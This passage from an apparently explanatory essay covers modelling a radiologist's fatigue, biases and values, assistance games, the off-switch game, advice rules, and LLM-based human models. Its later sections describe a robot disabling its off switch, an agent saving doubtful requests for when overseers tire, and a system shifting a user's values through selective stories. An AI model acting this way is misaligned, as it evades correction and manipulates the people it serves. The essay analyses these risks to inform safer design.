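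Kwon and colleagues call avoiding the gamble suboptimal, but a person who gives up one point on average for certainty may simply like certainty. Whether the choice was a mistake would matter if the robot were choosing the tower on the person's behalf, but it only had to keep its arm out of the way.

### One hidden state for fatigue, bias and values

An AI system can use more than one representation. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. Here the hidden part of the state is h = (f, w, v), where f is the radiologist's current fatigue, w is a set of bias parameters, such as the weight the radiologist gives to alerts, and v is the radiologist's values. Fatigue changes within hours, biases change slowly with feedback, and the simplest version of the model treats values as fixed.

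The system keeps a belief B, which gives a probability for every combination of the three. When the radiologist takes action a, the system updates the belief:

new B(h′) ∝ P(a | x, m, h′) × Σ P(h′ | h, what has happened since) × B(h)

The sum runs over all the earlier states h and carries the old belief forward. It moves probability towards higher fatigue if the radiologist has read another 20 scans, and towards lower fatigue after lunch. The factor in front is the human model, which gives more weight to the combinations that predicted what the radiologist did. The symbol ∝ means the system then rescales the results to add up to 1.

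All five representations fit this formula. A hard constraint sets the probability of some actions to zero. Noise and the effort a decision takes determine how reliably the radiologist picks the better option. Biases change the belief on which the radiologist bases the choice, and fatigue makes each decision depend on the one before.

The system then looks for the plan with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it would learn along the way. FALCON plans around a fatigue curve that it assumes in advance, and EDA-L2D learns when a person's accuracy changes, but neither investigates why accuracy changes. In the combined model, an action that helps no patient today can still be the best choice if what the system learns from it improves many later decisions.

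If fatigue, alert weight and the relative harm of a missed cancer each have five possible levels, there are 125 combinations, which a computer can easily track. Planning is much harder, because the next ten acceptances or rejections could come in 1,024 different sequences, each leading to a different belief.

### Two explanations of an override

Suppose a radiologist accepts one alert early in a shift and overrides another late. The system starts by giving two explanations equal probability. If fatigue is responsible, the radiologist overrides 10% of such alerts early in the shift and 40% late. If the radiologist's values differ from those the system assumed, the rate is 25% at both times. The system then shows the late case again the next morning, when a radiologist who had been tired would repeat the override 10% of the time and one with different values would repeat it 90% of the time.

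| What the radiologist did | Probability under fatigue | Probability under different values | Belief in fatigue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an early alert | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| Overrode a late alert | 40% | 25% | 66% |
| Overrode the same alert next morning | 10% | 90% | 18% |

After the first two decisions, the probability of fatigue is 66%, since 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for fatigue and 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19 for different values. The repeated override raises the probability of different values from 34% to 82%. If the radiologist had accepted the alert in the morning, the probability of fatigue would have risen to 95%. The repeat changes the odds between the explanations by a factor of nine, whereas a late override changes them by a factor of only 1.6, so it would take almost five late overrides in a row to provide as much evidence.

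The system can also calculate whether the second look is worth the radiologist's time. Suppose it will either take over late cases, which is the right response to fatigue, or stop showing weak alerts, which is the right response to different values. The right response gains 10 points and the wrong one loses 10. Acting at once on the 66% belief gains 3.2 points on average, while asking for the second look before acting gains 8.0. The second look is therefore worthwhile if the radiologist's time is valued at less than about 4.8 points.

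However, a repeated override is evidence for any lasting cause, not only for values. A radiologist who wrongly believes that the alerts are unreliable will still believe it in the morning, and one who has read about an old scar in the woman's file will still know about it. If the system had started with fatigue, values and a lasting bias as equally likely, and the bias made the same predictions as values, then after the repeat it would assign 45% each to values and bias and 10% to fatigue. To distinguish bias from values, the system could ask the radiologist to estimate the chance of cancer. If the evidence supports 6%, an estimate of 2% suggests a bias or an overlooked finding, while an estimate of 6% suggests values.

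The radiologist may also remember the case and repeat the earlier answer to be consistent, so waiting longer or presenting the case differently would make a better test.

### When the person is planning too

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalised a similar problem in which the person also adapts to the system. Researchers now call this an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ it depends on, so both benefit when the person helps the robot learn θ.

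In one example, a person makes two office supplies, then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51, the person slightly prefers paperclips. A person who considers only the value of their own two items makes two paperclips. A robot that started with all values of θ equally likely then learns only that θ is at least 0.5, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 points. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 points, but a robot that interprets this as a hint makes 50 of each, worth 50 points.

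An override can be a hint in the same way. A radiologist who knows that the system learns from rejections might reject a borderline alert that they would otherwise have accepted, to stop the system from sending many slightly weaker ones. A system that treated every decision as being only about the present case would overestimate how much this radiologist dislikes recalls.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to solving a POMDP, and that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ. The proof requires θ to stay fixed and to be the person's only private information. Fatigue that the radiologist can feel and that changes during the day violates these conditions. A designer can avoid this problem by using a fixed model of the radiologist, as in the override example, but that leaves out teaching.

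Solving such games is still difficult. Earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400 in a building game similar to Minecraft. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over beliefs is generally still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. The paper gives an exact solution for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, which showing a case again the next morning does not quite do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a person and an assistant who learn over repeated games. Its efficient algorithms approach at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best joint strategy's reward, and it proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

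### How human error weakens the case for deferring

A robot in an assistance game has a reason to let people stop it, because they know what they want and it does not. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out how the strength of this reason depends on the person's reliability. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

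Suppose there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 points to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 7 if they always decide correctly, because they stop every harmful action. If they decide wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, which is better than acting only when e is below 30%. With equal stakes, this is the standard deferral rule again.

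With a perfectly rational person, the robot never loses by waiting. For an imperfect person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula, assuming that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow an action when it is slightly better for them. A correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. If the robot's belief about an action's value to the person is normally distributed with a mean (μ) of 1 and a standard deviation (σ) of 2, waiting for a person who never makes mistakes gains 0.40 points over acting without waiting. If the person makes mistakes as described by the Boltzmann choice model, waiting gains 0.21 points at a precision of 1 and loses 0.21 points at a precision of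 0.25. A robot that is certain of what the person wants has no reason to wait for someone who makes mistakes.

This is the right answer for some people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a robot working with a boundedly rational person will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about that person's preferences.

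Suppose the radiologist's late overrides are wrong 40% of the time and the system's own proposals 30% of the time. By this calculation, the system should act without asking in the evening. But at that point it is only 66% confident that fatigue explains the overrides. If the radiologist instead has different values, the system takes the decision away from someone who was using it correctly. It also no longer receives the overrides that might have revealed its mistake.

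Making the system more uncertain does not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their game also assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source, and decide for itself. A hospital that wants tired radiologists to keep their veto should therefore make the veto a hard constraint on the AI system rather than let it depend on an estimate of who is more reliable.

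### Learning when to advise

A much simpler model of the person can be useful if the system only has to decide whether to give advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a rule on 6,250 earlier predictions by 250 people. The rule uses the facts of a case, an algorithm's risk estimate and the person's first answer to predict whether the estimate is closer to the truth than the answer. If so, the system shows the estimate and lets the person revise their answer.

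They tested it with 1,096 online participants, who each estimated, for 50 criminal defendants, the chance that the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error. In the error columns, an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk".

| Advice | Score | Compliant defendants rated high-risk | Violators rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
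| At random | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Learned rule | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Whenever the algorithm really was closer | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The learned rule showed advice in 37% of cases and did slightly better than always showing it. The last row shows how much a perfect rule could add, but no real system could follow that rule because it uses the outcomes. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

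About 33% of the defendants were violators, so a participant who ignored every description and answered 30% each time would have scored about 0.78, the same as participants with the learned rule. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from moving people away from extreme guesses, and little from combining their knowledge with the algorithm's output.

The rule also changed which errors people made. Per 1,000 defendants, people rated about 102 fewer compliant defendants as high-risk than they did with constant advice, but about 31 more violators as low-risk. Someone who considers a missed violation more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm would prefer constant advice. Training a rule only on accuracy in effect counts the two errors as equally bad, without finding out how people weigh them.

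People gave advice more weight when they saw it less often. With the learned rule, they moved 81% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate on average, compared with 32% when they always saw it. The learned rule showed advice only on selected cases, which could explain some of the gap, but people also moved 77% of the way when advice came at random. Within that group, those who happened to get less advice gave it more weight. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. If it holds for radiologists, hiding unhelpful alerts would make them take the remaining ones more seriously, including those that are wrong.

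The participants were not judges, and the rule does not track fatigue or values. Noti and Chen suggest adding people's past behaviour and signs of confidence or engagement. In *Cognitive AI*, Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues describe richer models, based on human memory, that infer a partner's hidden preferences. These models improved coordination in simulated rescue missions, but tests with simulated partners can't show whether the inferred preferences would match those of real people.

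### Can a language model stand in for the human model?

Most of these systems need a model of human behavior built for a single task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build one for any experiment that can be described in words. They created this model, Centaur, by fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 70B on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments.

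For people whose data were held out of training, Centaur gave the choice each person actually made a probability of about 64% (geometric mean), compared with 57% for specialised psychological models. Centaur also did better when a familiar task had a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a choice between two options became a choice between three. It predicted answers in logical reasoning better than the original Llama, although its training data contained no experiments on logic.

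Critics doubt that Centaur makes its predictions by understanding the tasks. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with "Please choose option A". Centaur often kept choosing the answer that would have been correct under the original instructions. This suggests it had learned shortcuts in the data, but Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, and their result does not explain Centaur's accurate predictions for new people. Researchers at the University of Bristol found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differ considerably from people's.

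*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and could probably fit any data that is regular enough. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives the example of a task that separates people who plan ahead from those who repeat what worked before. Centaur reproduces the mixture of the two but has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead.

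An AI system can predict whether the radiologist will accept the next alert without modeling the mechanism behind that decision. It needs such a model to predict the effect of a break or a different kind of alert, unless its training data contain similar changes. Centaur also outputs a single probability for each choice, which does not separate fatigue, bias and values. A system that used Centaur as its human model could predict an override but not determine whether to offer a rest or stop showing the alert.

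A simulator can still help people build models that separate them. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between products with expert ratings, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple rule did not. Under that rule, people count positive ratings and use the best expert's rating only to break ties. The comparison suggested that people combine the two, and a revised rule that did so fitted about as well as Centaur and was still easy to read.

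General-purpose language models may assume that people are more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices between thousands of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. For people's actual choices, the correlation was 0.48. When GPT-4o was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions came closer to what people did.

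When the models inferred people's preferences from their choices, their conclusions had a correlation of up to 0.97 with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that other people are rational. A system that makes this assumption would tend to interpret a tired radiologist's rejections as preferences. If the hospital asked other staff whether the system's account of the radiologist seemed plausible, they might agree with it because they make the same mistake.

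Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. That study did not test how models predict people's decisions, so it remains unclear whether newer models expect human partners to be biased. A developer can check this by comparing a model's predictions with the decisions of the people who will use the system.

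### Using the human model against the person

A model that predicts when people make mistakes can help prevent those mistakes, or help an agent time its requests to cause them. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people missed more of the dangerous commands late in a session. An agent rewarded for getting its actions approved would therefore do best to save its most doubtful requests until then. A planner that can predict approval and choose when to ask will find this strategy without being programmed to deceive.

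A system rewarded for agreement would also exploit anchoring by showing its answer before the radiologist had formed a view, even where that made diagnoses worse. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that developers should judge an assistant by how the whole interaction turns out. An answer that a user likes may encourage them to rely on the system too much later, while a request for clarification may annoy them but improve the joint work.

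A partner's values complicate planning because the system may change them. Suppose a radiologist considers a missed cancer as bad as 9 needless recalls and rejects an alert for a woman with a 6% chance of cancer. If a needless recall is one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.94 units from recalling her and 0.54 from not recalling her, so accepting the alert would be a loss of 0.40. If the system keeps showing stories of missed cancers until the radiologist considers a miss as bad as 24 needless recalls, the expected harm of not recalling her rises to 1.44, and accepting the alert becomes a gain of 0.50. A system that measures success by the radiologist's final values will score this change in values as an improvement.

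The radiologist may also have learned from the stories how harmful missed cancers are. Preventing every change in values would rule out education, so a designer needs a way to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation.

### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat both preferences and beliefs as hidden states that interaction can change. They describe earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, who showed that common training methods differ in whether they favour a person's early, immediate or later preferences. Carroll and colleagues also considered allowing only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that this would often recommend doing nothing. They propose five limits instead:

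- Inner coherence: the system should not increase conflict between what a person wants now and their longer-term goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- Bounded influence: the system should not shift preferences too far or too fast compared with a chosen baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not grow.
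- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The limit on influence has the most definite form. If v_t stands for the person's preferences at time t and d for a measure of distance, then

Σ d(expected v_t with the system, expected v_t under the baseline) ≤ B

where B is the total change allowed, with a separate cap on the change at each step. In the example, a hospital might let the system move the radiologist's ratio from 9 to 10 over a year, but not to 24.

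These limits would rule out some clear abuses, but each depends on choices that Kanwal and Tran leave open. The baseline could be no system or a good human teacher, and the two would allow very different amounts of change. Reflective endorsement judges a change by the preferences the person has at the end, so a system that changed someone enough could pass it, and only the other limits would stop that system. The limit on influence requires an estimate of the person's values over time. Since behaviour alone does not reveal those values, a system could mistake growing fatigue for a change in values, or the reverse, and enforce the limit wrongly.

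Kanwal and Tran have not tested their framework with people. Epistemic integrity would be the easiest limit to test in a clinic, because radiologists can estimate the chance of cancer and the hospital can later compare their estimates with the outcomes. A hospital can also restrict how the system uses its model of the human. It could allow the system to use signs of fatigue to offer a break or arrange a second reading, but not to decide when or how to ask for approval.
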